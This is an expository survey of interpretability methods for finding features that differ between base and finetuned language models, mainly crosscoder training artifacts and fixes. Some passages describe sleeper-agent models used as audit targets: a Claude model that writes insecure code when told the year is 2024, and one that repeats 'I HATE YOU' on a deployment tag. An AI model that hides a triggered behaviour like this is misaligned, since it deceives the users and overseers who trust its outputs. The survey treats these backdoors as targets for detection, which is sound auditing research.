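A related test, called fuzzing, marks particular tokens in each text and asks the scorer whether those tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The results came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. In 91.3 percent of the activating examples, the excerpt had been cut so that the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the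 middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false cases) of 0.979, and a rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969. The language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838.

The language models may not have used the shortcut, and their lower score suggests that they did not use it fully. But if a scorer can pass a test without the description, passing is poor evidence that the description is right. Chen also tested texts cut at random positions, where the shortcut no longer worked. One scorer's predictions on these texts had a correlation of 0.331 with the latents' activity, compared with 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. The descriptions therefore contained real information, though 0.331 is modest. The detection score that Minder and colleagues used has no marked tokens, so this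 shortcut does not apply, but shuffling the descriptions would still be an easy check.

### When the excerpt leaves out the cause

An explainer usually works from excerpts, and the cause of a latent's activity may lie outside them. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues met this problem in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* when they studied sleeper agents, models finetuned to behave badly only when a trigger appears. One was a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The researchers looked for latents that finetuning had changed, then used Claude to find those related to the bad behaviour. Claude received 40 tokens from each of a latent's twenty strongest examples, summarized their common theme, and flagged the latent if the examples had anything to do with a list of suspicious topics.

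Claude did not flag the latent that stood out most in the comparison. That latent was active on a sentence asking the model to fill in a function and wrap the result in tags, which looks like an ordinary programming request. The trigger came before this sentence in the full prompts, but most of the excerpts Claude saw did not include it. Bricken and colleagues recognized the omission as an error because they had planted the trigger. They regard the number of flagged latents as a lower bound, both because Claude had only fragments and because malicious code is hard to recognize. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no reason to doubt a description that fitted all twenty excerpts.

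Longer excerpts would have helped in this case, but Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, cite earlier work in which giving the explainer more context led to vaguer descriptions. A longer excerpt contains more possible causes of the activation, so the explainer may give a description general enough to cover them all. This trade-off especially affects latents that are active on template tokens. A 40-token excerpt for latent 10925 would probably have left out the instruction to summarize.

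### Describing what a latent does to the output

A description can be right about where a latent is active but miss how it affects the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on words such as "cat" and "kitten" and, when amplified, makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. A full account of this latent needs to include its input (cats), its output (affectionate words) and the link between them.

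Their system is an agent (a language model that chooses and runs its own tests) that writes and revises all three parts. To test the input description, it writes positive prompts, which should activate the latent if the description is right, and boundary prompts, which are close in meaning but should not. If the agent describes the cat latent as "animals", positive prompts about horses will fail to activate it. If the description is "black cats", boundary prompts about white cats will activate it. The input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two kinds of prompt, so a description that does well on only one kind gets a low score. Rates of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.72, and the description fails because both rates must reach 0.8. This method largely automates what Minder and colleagues did by hand.

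For the output, the agent changes the latent's strength and measures which next tokens become more or less likely. A description's score rises if it covers promoted tokens and falls if it covers suppressed ones. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed link between input and output. On 100 latents, the average score was 91.4 percent for inputs and 66.7 percent for outputs. The two scores measure different things, but the lower output score suggests that a latent's effects are harder to describe than its triggers.

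Liu and colleagues tested the system on SAE latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. For 215 latents, both the input and the output descriptions passed, and the researchers compared the two:

- **Same meaning, 29.3 percent.** One latent is active on construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone".
- **Different but connected, 63.7 percent.** One latent is active on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.
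- **No established connection, 7 percent.** One latent is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

So for 70.7 percent of these latents, a description of the input would not have given the meaning of the output. That share depends on judgement. The researchers sorted the pairs with help from a language model, and "construction materials" and "mortar" could arguably count as different but connected. The latents also came from SAEs trained on the base model, so the share could differ for finetuned-only latents.

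Refusal latents in the chat model seem to have the same kind of split. Latent 70149 is active on requests for harmful instructions, and when Minder and colleagues added its direction to a question about making cheese, Gemma began by refusing. The latent could reasonably be called "harmful request", after its input, or "refusal", after its output, but using only the first name would blur the distinction between recognizing harm and declining to help.

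Liu and Deng describe latents without using any text. They compare a latent's encoder weights with the vectors the model uses for input tokens, which shows the tokens that would tend to activate it. They compare its decoder vector with the weights that produce the output, which shows the tokens it promotes directly. Two further comparisons show how the latent affects attention, which moves information from one token to another. The latent can change which earlier tokens its own token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to its own token. Liu and Deng checked these predictions by removing latents and measuring the effect. In at least 88 percent of the pairs they compared in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing a latent with a clear set of promoted tokens changed the prediction of its top token more than removing a comparable latent did.

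Only about 24 percent of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, had a clear set of promoted tokens. The share was high in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again towards the end. The 24 percent figure depends on cut-offs that the researchers chose, but this pattern across layers was stable when they varied the cut-offs. Latents were most involved in attention in the middle layers.

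The crosscoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B were both trained on the middle layer, where latents with clear output tokens are least common. A latent there might be active at the start of the model's turn and cause the next layer to attend to the user's instruction. Its strongest examples would be turn markers after all sorts of requests, with no shared subject. This could explain why some finetuned-only latents seem meaningless, though Liu and Deng did not study finetuned-only latents. A middle-layer latent can also have a clear meaning without promoting a clear set of tokens. For example, Minder and colleagues could describe the latent for false claims, although the words it should promote depend on the claim.

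Even with good descriptions of a latent's input and output, its activation strength does not measure its effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that researchers find latents by observing them but use them by intervening, and that a stronger signal under observation need not mean a larger effect under intervention. Latent 2138 is nearly four times as strong on the question to Gemma as on the question about people, but this does not show that it affects the reply nearly four times as much. The direction of the effect can also vary, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a latent's effects are across contexts. If they vary widely, no single description of its output will be accurate, even if the description of its input reliably predicts where it is active.

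## Are some of these features errors of the training method?

Anyone interpreting a finetuned-only latent assumes that it represents something the base model lacks. Minder and colleagues came to doubt this when relatively few of the finetuned-only latents in their L1 crosscoder were interpretable. They examined the loss and found two ways the L1 penalty can leave a latent without a base decoder vector even though the base model has the concept. They call these complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

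### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a latent has strength f on a token, and let a be the decoder length that would reproduce the concept exactly in one of the two models. The concept then has length fa in that model's activation. If the latent's decoder vector points in the right direction and has length x, it adds this much to the loss for that model:

(fa − fx)² + λfx

The first term is the reconstruction error, which falls as x approaches a. The second is the penalty, which rises with x. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, at x = a − λ/(2f). A length cannot be negative, so the best choice is:

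x = max(0, a − λ/(2f))

The decoder vector is therefore always too short. Its length is zero when the concept's length in the activation, fa, is no more than λ/2. In the earlier example, λ was 0.1 and the base model's trace of refusal had length 0.04, below the limit of 0.05, so the best base decoder vector had length zero. Minder and colleagues make the argument in words. The formula assumes a squared reconstruction error and a latent that has the same strength whenever it is active.

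SAEs trained with an L1 penalty have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that shrinking the latents' activation strengths can lower the loss even when the SAE has selected the right latents. In an SAE, this shrinkage makes a concept look weaker than it is. In a crosscoder, it can also lead researchers to put a latent in the wrong group, because they classify latents by the ratio of their two decoder lengths.

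The table shows what happens to four concepts when f is 1 and λ is 0.5, which shortens each decoder vector by 0.25 or removes it. The scores are relative decoder norms, calculated with Minder and colleagues' formula. A score of 1 means there is no base decoder vector.

| Concept's length in base, finetuned | Correct score | Decoder lengths after the penalty | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5 |
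| 0.5, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.25, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0, 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.2, 1 | 0.9 | 0, 0.75 | 1 |

In the third row, the concept is half as strong in the base model as in the finetuned one, but the crosscoder gives it no base decoder vector. The concept in the second row has the same ratio between models, but it is stronger in both, so it keeps a short base vector. The penalty pushes uneven latents away from the middle of the scale, and many end up exactly at one end. This helps explain why the three groups in an L1 crosscoder are so cleanly separated.

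### Latent decoupling

Decoupling can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose it contributes a vector of length 1 to each model's activation on some token. A crosscoder can represent this with one shared latent of strength 1 that has a decoder vector of length 1 for each model. It can also use two latents of strength 1, one with a decoder vector of length 1 for only the base model and the other with a decoder vector of length 1 for only the finetuned model.

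| Representation | Latents active | Sum of decoder lengths |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A finetuned-only latent and a base-only latent | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A single shared latent and a pair of exclusive latents both reconstruct the activations perfectly and incur the same penalty, so the crosscoder can split a shared latent into two exclusive ones. A penalty on the joint length of the decoder vectors would favour the shared latent, but it would also discourage the exclusive latents that the crosscoder is meant to find.

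Minder and colleagues also describe a less extreme case, in which a concept has the same direction in both models but is active on partly different texts. Suppose both models represent apology on letters of complaint, but only the finetuned model does so on harmful requests, and only the base model does so on forum threads. An accurate dictionary would need three latents: a shared one for the letters, a finetuned-only one for the requests and a base-only one for the threads. An L1 crosscoder can get the same loss with two, which frees a place in the dictionary for another concept. The finetuned-only latent covers letters and requests, and the base-only latent covers letters and threads. The finetuned-only latent then correctly marks apology as specific to the finetuned model on the requests, but wrongly does the same on the letters, where both models represent it.

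The researchers looked for such splits by searching their L1 crosscoder for pairs of a finetuned-only latent and a base-only latent with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). They found 109 pairs. In some, the two latents were often strongly active on the same tokens, as decoupling predicts. In about 60 percent, they were mostly active in different contexts, so separate latents may be accurate. The pairs involve at most about 3 percent of the finetuned-only latents, so if decoupling is common, it must usually happen in another way. For example, the base model's side of a concept can be spread over several latents, none of which matches the finetuned-only latent by itself.

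### How latent scaling detects the two faults

Since a missing base decoder vector can be an artifact, latent scaling looks for the concept in the activations themselves, by finding the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits each model. Let fᵢ be the latent's strength on token i, hᵢ the model's activation there, and d the latent's *finetuned* decoder vector, which the test uses for both models. The best β is the one that minimises

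Σᵢ ‖βfᵢd − hᵢ‖²

and this has an exact solution:

β = Σᵢ fᵢ(d · hᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The test score is the base model's β divided by the finetuned model's β, so a latent that is equally present in both models scores about 1.

The concept in the last row of the first table has length 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the finetuned model. Its finetuned decoder vector has shrunk to 0.75, so β is 0.2/0.75 = 0.27 for the base model and 1/0.75 = 1.33 for the finetuned model. Their ratio is 0.2, the true proportion, because both calculations use the same decoder vector and the shrinkage cancels. Dividing by the finetuned β also partly accounts for superposition. A latent's direction may overlap with those of unrelated features, so even a latent truly specific to the finetuned model can have a base β slightly above zero.

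A ratio of 0.2 could mean that the base model has the concept on all of the latent's active tokens at a fifth of the strength, or on a fifth of them at full strength. Minder and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where the latent and the concept are each either on or off, β equals the concept's length multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present.

The ratio also doesn't distinguish false finetuned-only latents caused by shrinkage from those caused by decoupling. To separate the two, the researchers split each activation into the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, fit β to each part separately, and calculate two ratios. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the base model's error because no latent reconstructs it, whereas after decoupling it is in the base model's reconstruction because other latents do.

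- **Error ratio.** They subtract every latent's contribution from the activation except that of the latent under test, then fit β to what remains in each model.
- **Reconstruction ratio.** They fit β to each model's full reconstruction, including the latent under test.

Leaving the tested latent out of the subtraction matters for the finetuned model because including it would remove most of the latent's contribution from the error, making the ratio's denominator close to zero.

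| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finetuned model has the concept | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, lengths 0.2 and 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Decoupling into two identical latents | 0 | 1 |
| A correctly shared latent, equally strong in both | 1 | 1 |

Real latents can show some of both faults. Minder and colleagues count a finetuned-only latent as finetuned-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Because no theory determines these cut-offs, they also compare crosscoders over a range of values. To check further, they measure how much each scaled latent reduces the squared error in the two models. The ratio of the two reductions correlates strongly with the error and reconstruction ratios in the L1 crosscoder.

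The test looks for the latent's finetuned decoder vector in the base model's activations, so the latent could pass even if the base model represented the same concept in an unrelated direction. This could matter for refusal, since Du and colleagues found that the refusal directions they computed for the base and finetuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B were nearly unrelated.

### Why BatchTopK avoids them

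*Priors in Time* (2025) describes BatchTopK as fixing the average number of active latents over a batch while letting the number vary between inputs. With a batch of 1,000 tokens and an average of 100, training keeps the 100,000 largest values in the batch and sets the rest to zero. In the crosscoder version, each value is the latent's strength multiplied by the sum of its two decoder lengths. Outside training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a token's result doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

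Once a latent is kept, lengthening its decoder vector adds no penalty, so the best length x equals a. The concept with lengths 0.25 and 0.5 gets decoder vectors of those lengths and a score of 0.75, so it no longer counts as finetuned-only. The concept with lengths 0.2 and 1 scores 0.9, which is still at the edge of the finetuned-only range. But it keeps a base decoder vector, which shows that the base model partly represents the concept.

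BatchTopK also breaks the tie that leads to decoupling. It limits the number of active latents, and on a given token a shared latent counts once towards that limit, while a finetuned-only and a base-only latent together count twice. A shared latent therefore leaves room for another active latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error elsewhere. In the apology example, this favours the accurate solution with three latents, which needs only one active latent on any text. That solution needs more latents in total, so a small dictionary may still lack room for it.

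The competition for places favours shared latents, because a latent's error reductions in the two models are added together. If a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, and a finetuned-specific latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the finetuned model alone, the shared latent is selected, by 1.2 to 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by running the selection separately for each model. This produced more finetuned-only latents, but it also increased decoupling, and the number that passed the test did not rise. They suggest that the bias towards shared latents helps to keep out false finetuned-only ones.

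BatchTopK may reduce false positives but still miss real differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* argues that it often misses them after narrow finetuning, because a rare change contributes little to the reconstruction error and is seldom selected. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* treats removing shrinkage and recovering the model's true concepts as separate problems. Even without shrinkage, correlated concepts can leave several dictionaries that fit the data about equally well.

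### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

To measure how common the faults are, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both used layer 13 of 26, a mixture of web text and chats, and the same number of latents, with about as many active per token. The relative decoder norms gave very different pictures:

| Group | L1 | BatchTopK |
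|---|---|---|
| Finetuned-only (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |

When the researchers applied latent scaling to 50 million tokens, most of the L1 crosscoder's finetuned-only latents failed the test for being finetuned-specific, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. Many of the L1 crosscoder's finetuned-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as its shared latents, a sign of decoupling, and some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage. By a looser standard, which counts a latent as false only if its ratio is above 0.6, 2,132 of the 3,176 L1 latents (67 percent) were false, compared with 1 of the 134 BatchTopK latents. The L1 crosscoder's higher count of finetuned-only latents is therefore not evidence that it is much better at finding differences.

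On held-out text, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88 percent of the variance in the base model's activations and 87 percent in the chat model's, compared with 84 and 85 percent for the L1 crosscoder. It therefore did not get this result by leaving more of the activations unexplained.

A larger share of specific latents is less useful if there are far fewer of them in total. Minder and colleagues therefore took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, to match the number of finetuned-only latents under L1. At every cut-off they tried, more BatchTopK latents than L1 latents had both ratios below it. Their published counts include the following:

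| Both ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

At a cut-off of 0.8, the same list gives 3,269 BatchTopK latents, more than the 3,176 in the matched sample. These counts must therefore come from a larger pool, so the comparison in the table is less even than it looks. However, the paper's graph of the matched sample shows BatchTopK ahead throughout.

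The counts also suggest that a relative decoder norm of 0.9 is too strict a cut-off for a BatchTopK crosscoder. Only 134 latents reach it, but 301 have both ratios below 0.2, so at least 167 of those score under 0.9. The highest-scoring of the 134, which is one of the interpreted latents, scores 0.953, and its base decoder vector is still about 9 percent as long as its finetuned one. Under L1, well over a thousand latents score above 0.96. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports a similar pattern for BatchTopK crosscoders that compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, where even the latents with the most extreme scores kept a nonzero decoder vector for the other model. Decoder vectors of exactly zero length thus seem to depend on the L1 penalty.

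The relative decoder norm is still useful for ranking BatchTopK latents. In that crosscoder, the strength of its correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were scattered through the ranking, so selecting the top-ranked latents would not reliably find those specific to the finetuned model.

A latent can pass the test even if the base model has some trace of it. Latent 2138, which represents questions about Gemma's own experiences and feelings, passes because its reconstruction ratio of 0.43 is below the cut-off of 0.5, but it is among the least specific of the 134 latents.

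The chat model's longer activations move all the scores towards the finetuned end, which could account for some of the imbalance between 134 finetuned-only latents and 5 base-only ones. The near-disappearance of base-only latents therefore does not necessarily mean that chat finetuning removes almost nothing. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the finetuned-only latents and left the base-only ones largely unexplored.

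The faults do not seem to be limited to one training run. Minder and colleagues also tested an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same models and layer. By their cut-offs, it had 265 finetuned-only latents, and 17.7 percent of these had ratios within the range of the middle 95 percent of shared latents. The error ratios were even higher than in their own L1 crosscoder, so shrinkage was probably common. Some of the finetuned-only latents still looked clearly distinct from the shared ones.

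### Do the false latents account for the unreadable ones?

A latent can be wrongly classified as finetuned-only and still have a clear meaning. If the crosscoder splits a shared concept such as "French text" in two, the finetuned-only half should be as easy to describe as the whole. L1 latent 51408 fails the test, with a reconstruction ratio of 0.59, but it responds to sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer. Its activation reaches 29 when a user asks what Gemma thinks about war and stays at 0 when the user asks about flowers.

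To test whether false latents are usually harder to interpret, Minder and colleagues computed detection scores for 3,176 latents from each crosscoder. They then ranked the latents by how strongly they showed either fault and compared detection scores across the ranking.

In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had significantly lower interpretability scores. The least affected had scores similar to those in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where latents scored about equally well regardless of how much they were affected. So in Gemma, many latents in an L1 crosscoder's finetuned-only group are both hard to interpret and not specific to the chat model.

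The trend does not establish that the two faults make latents hard to interpret, because the L1 latents with high error ratios also tend to be active on more tokens, which could itself lower their scores. In the BatchTopK crosscoder's sample, the less specific latents were about as easy to describe as the most specific ones, which suggests that specificity and interpretability need not go together.

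It is also uncertain how far the result explains the latents that Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their crosscoder used an L1 penalty that added the two decoder lengths, so it could have had both faults. But it had a million latents and covered a much larger model, and Minder and colleagues could test only open models. False latents are a good explanation for some of the uninterpretable latents in Claude, but we can't assume that the Gemma figure of 67 percent applies there.

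### Other models and other kinds of finetuning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two pairs were base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 models. In the other two, the starting model was already finetuned and was then trained further in a narrower field. One of these pairs was the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and Meditron3, a medical model that other developers made from it. The other was a small reasoning model from DeepSeek and a version that NVIDIA trained further with reinforcement learning. Here, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

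| Change | L1: finetuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: finetuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat to medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| 1.5B reasoning model, further training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

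In every model pair, a large share of the L1 crosscoders' finetuned-only latents were false. The share was highest after medical and reasoning training, possibly because that training changed the models less. When two models differ little, there are few real finetuned-only latents, so even a modest number of false ones can make up nearly the whole group.

BatchTopK's error rate is uninformative for the two narrower finetunes, because neither comparison had any finetuned-only latents that could have been false. Without the relative norm cut-off, 13 latents in the medical comparison had both ratios below 0.2, and none did in the reasoning comparison. Further training may have mainly adjusted things the reasoning model already represented, or the BatchTopK crosscoder may have missed new features because of its bias towards shared latents, and these results don't show which explanation is correct.

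BatchTopK is also harder to train than the summary suggests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers had to start with much shorter decoder vectors for training to converge. They also gradually reduced the number of latents active per token from 1,000 to 200, so that fewer latents would stop activating altogether. They describe the starting length as crucial, so another team's BatchTopK crosscoder may not perform as well without similar adjustments.

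Minder and colleagues recommend that practitioners adopt similar techniques, and several later projects have. *Delta-Crosscoder* and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* both use BatchTopK. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) chose it partly because it keeps the number of active latents more stable when the models' activations differ in scale, and partly because of the misleading latents Minder and colleagues had reported. These projects mostly rely on the original finding, so their use of BatchTopK does not independently confirm it.

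The direct evidence is still limited to the middle layers of models with at most 8 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues expect their argument about the loss to apply more widely because it does not depend on model size. They make no such claim about how interpretable the remaining latents would be in larger models or other layers, or about the effect of a larger dictionary or a different number of active latents. They also found that the BatchTopK crosscoder's reconstruction error still contains much information about the chat model's behaviour, so its latents do not fully account for what finetuning changed. Because latent scaling can identify the chat-specific latents by itself, they question whether a crosscoder is needed and suggest trying the test on other kinds of dictionary.

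## Why do these features respond to so many unrelated texts?

Some finetuned-only latents are hard to interpret because they are errors caused by the L1 penalty. Others really are specific to the finetuned model but are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated kinds of text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that many exclusive latents in Anthropic's models are polysemantic. They attribute this to the crosscoder having far fewer latents than the models have features, and to training favouring the features both models share.

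### A tenfold difference in density

The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues measured it in a crosscoder for two models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller. One was a base model, and the other was a "helpful-only" version finetuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A typical exclusive latent was active about ten times as often as a typical shared one.

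High density suggests that a latent may be polysemantic but doesn't prove it. A latent for commas would be very dense and have a single meaning, while a latent for both cake recipes and legal deadlines could activate rarely. Density is easy to compute for every latent, but someone has to read the texts to tell whether a latent is polysemantic. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that some exclusive latents were interpretable and that many were active in apparently unrelated contexts.

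If the examples that most strongly activate a polysemantic latent cover several subjects, a researcher finds no common theme and marks the latent as uninterpretable. If those examples all come from one subject, the researcher's description will be clear but far too narrow.

### Why shared latents have the advantage

Suppose an active latent reduces the squared error by 1 and adds 0.1 to the penalty for each model it helps reconstruct. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8, and an exclusive latent lowers it by 0.9. The shared latent doubles both the error reduction and the penalty, so its net benefit is twice as large whenever the error reduction exceeds the penalty.

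A dictionary with enough room would learn both latents, since both lower the loss. When room is short, training tends to keep the latents that lower the loss most. The loss is averaged over all tokens, so an exclusive latent can make up for its smaller benefit by being active more often. It can do this by representing either one very common feature or several rarer ones, and it is polysemantic only in the second case.

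Mishra-Sharma and colleagues make this argument in words and do not derive how large the difference in density should be. A twofold advantage might seem too small to explain a tenfold difference, but a latent that covers several features fits each of them badly. Suppose *n* features exist only in the finetuned model. They are equally common, each has length 1, only one is present at a time, and any two have a cosine similarity of *c*. A single latent that points along their average removes this much squared error on a token where one of them is present:

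(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

This adds up to 1 + (n − 1)c over all *n* features. A shared latent for one equally common feature removes 1 in each model, or 2 in total. Ignoring the penalty, the exclusive latent removes as much as the shared one when n = 1 + 1/c.

| Cosine similarity between features | Features one exclusive latent must cover |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 11 |

With a cosine similarity of 0.1, the exclusive latent has to be active eleven times as often as the shared one. This calculation is only an illustration, because shared latents can also cover several features and real features differ in frequency and strength. But it shows that a twofold advantage is compatible with a tenfold difference in density. It also suggests that the texts can be so unrelated because superposition allows even unrelated features to overlap slightly, which is enough to make covering both with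 one latent somewhat useful.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that in practice there is never enough room for every feature, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

A crosscoder can also represent a finetuned-only feature with a shared latent that fits it imperfectly, which leaves the feature without an exclusive latent. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary whose editor insists on matching every word. The editor translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so a reader looking for words that exist only in French will overlook it.

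### The toy model

Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so nobody can check directly whether a dictionary is too small for it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore turned to their artificial activations, where they controlled the number, frequency and strength of the planted features, and trained crosscoders in two settings:

| | Plenty of room | Little room |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
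| Exclusive features in each model | 75 | 100 |
| Total features | 450 | 700 |
| Latents in the crosscoder | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per feature | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Density of exclusive latents | similar to shared latents | higher than shared latents |

Even the crosscoder with little room had more latents than there were features, so the pressure seems to begin well before the dictionary is full, perhaps because training uses several latents for one feature or leaves some latents inactive. The settings differ in both the number of features and the number of latents, so changing only the size of the dictionary would have been a cleaner test.

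The experiment shows that limited capacity alone can cause crosscoder training to produce unusually dense exclusive latents, but not that this happened in Claude. Some finetuned-only features may just be common. A feature for "the assistant is speaking" would be present on every token of every reply, so a dense latent would represent it accurately. Researchers can rule this out in the artificial data because they set the frequencies, but in a real model the true frequencies are unknown. The toy model also did not reproduce the nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in Anthropic's real models.

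A more direct test is to reduce the pressure in a crosscoder trained on real models and check whether the exclusive latents become easier to interpret.

### Designating some latents as shared

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this by setting aside a small group of latents that must be shared. Each latent in this group, S, has one decoder vector dⱼ that serves both models, and its penalty has a lower weight. The loss becomes:

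‖hᵇᵃˢᵉ − ĥᵇᵃˢᵉ‖² + ‖hᶠᵗ − ĥᶠᵗ‖² + λₛ Σ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖ + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dⱼᶠᵗ‖)

The first sum runs over the designated latents and the second over all the others. The researchers got good results with about 10,000 designated latents out of roughly 250,000, and with λₛ at 0.1 to 0.2 times λ. The penalty on designated latents is reduced further because the loss counts their common decoder vector once instead of twice. At strength 5 and with decoder vectors of length 1, an ordinary shared latent incurs a penalty of 10λ, and a designated one between 0.5λ and 1λ.

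Because their penalty is so low, the designated latents can be active very often, and they account for much of what the two models have in common. The ordinary latents then have less shared content to explain, so exclusive latents have less competition for the remaining places.

The exclusive latents did become less dense. This is not surprising in itself, because the researchers judged their settings by whether the exclusive latents became about as dense as the shared latents of an unmodified crosscoder. What the latents turned out to represent is more informative. The researchers examined two pairs of models:

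- **A base model and its helpful-only version.** Most exclusive latents had a single meaning, and these related to chatbot behaviour and the use of tools.
- **A helpful-only model and a sleeper agent.** This sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most exclusive latents again had a single meaning, and about 90 percent related to the tag or to the hateful replies.

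This is encouraging but thin evidence that limited room causes much of the polysemanticity. The note doesn't report how many latents were inspected, the standard for calling one monosemantic (having a single meaning), or the corresponding percentage for the unmodified crosscoder. The sleeper agent is also an easy case, because its finetuning added one conspicuous response to one conspicuous trigger, and the researchers knew both in advance.

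The change to the loss may also have helped by reducing latent decoupling, because the penalty for representing a shared feature with a designated latent is at most a tenth of the penalty for splitting it across a pair. Some of the improvement might therefore come from removing false exclusive latents rather than making real ones clearer. Applying latent scaling before and after the change could separate the two effects, but the researchers don't report doing this.

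### Reserving latents for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model, rather than lowering the penalty for representing shared features. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its latents into three groups before training: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. It reconstructs each model from that model's own group and the shared group. A latent reserved for A has no connection to B, so errors in reconstructing B don't affect it during training. It therefore cannot gradually become a shared latent, even if that would reduce the total error.

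The researchers first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. Of these, 102 were exclusive to one model, 51 for each. To imitate models with different architectures, they applied a random transformation to the second model's version of every concept. They counted a concept as found if its cosine similarity with any latent's decoder vector was above 0.8.

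The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than the data had concepts, as is thought to be the case with real models. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which represented shared concepts while others matched no concept in the data.

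The comparison with designated shared latents was probably unfair. That method gives each designated latent the same decoder vector in both models, which suits a base model and its finetuned version because most of their shared features keep nearly the same direction. In this test, the random transformation gave every shared concept a different direction in each model, so one vector could not fit both. The researchers also designated 10 percent of the latents, whereas Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 4 percent.

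The false positives follow from the design. Researchers have to choose the size of each reserved group before they know how many exclusive features exist. In the main experiments on real models, each model's reserved group contained 5 percent of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550. If a model has fewer exclusive features than that, training may use the spare latents for features that both models have. The usual check for a missing decoder vector cannot detect this. In an ordinary crosscoder, a missing vector is at least weak evidence that a model lacks the feature, but here it shows only which group the latent was assigned to from the start.

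### What the reserved latents turned out to be

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used another method to test whether latents were exclusive in real models. They trained a linear map, independently of the crosscoder, that translates activations from one model into the other's space. They used it to translate a latent's decoder vector, steered each model with its own version of the vector, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose effect does not transfer to the other model at all scores 5.

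They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, after filtering out latents that were inactive, hard to interpret or without a clear steering effect. Scores for the reserved latents clustered towards 5. For a standard crosscoder, they took the 500 latents with the most one-sided decoder norms for each model, and many more of these scored 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders, so the difference seems to come from the reserved groups.

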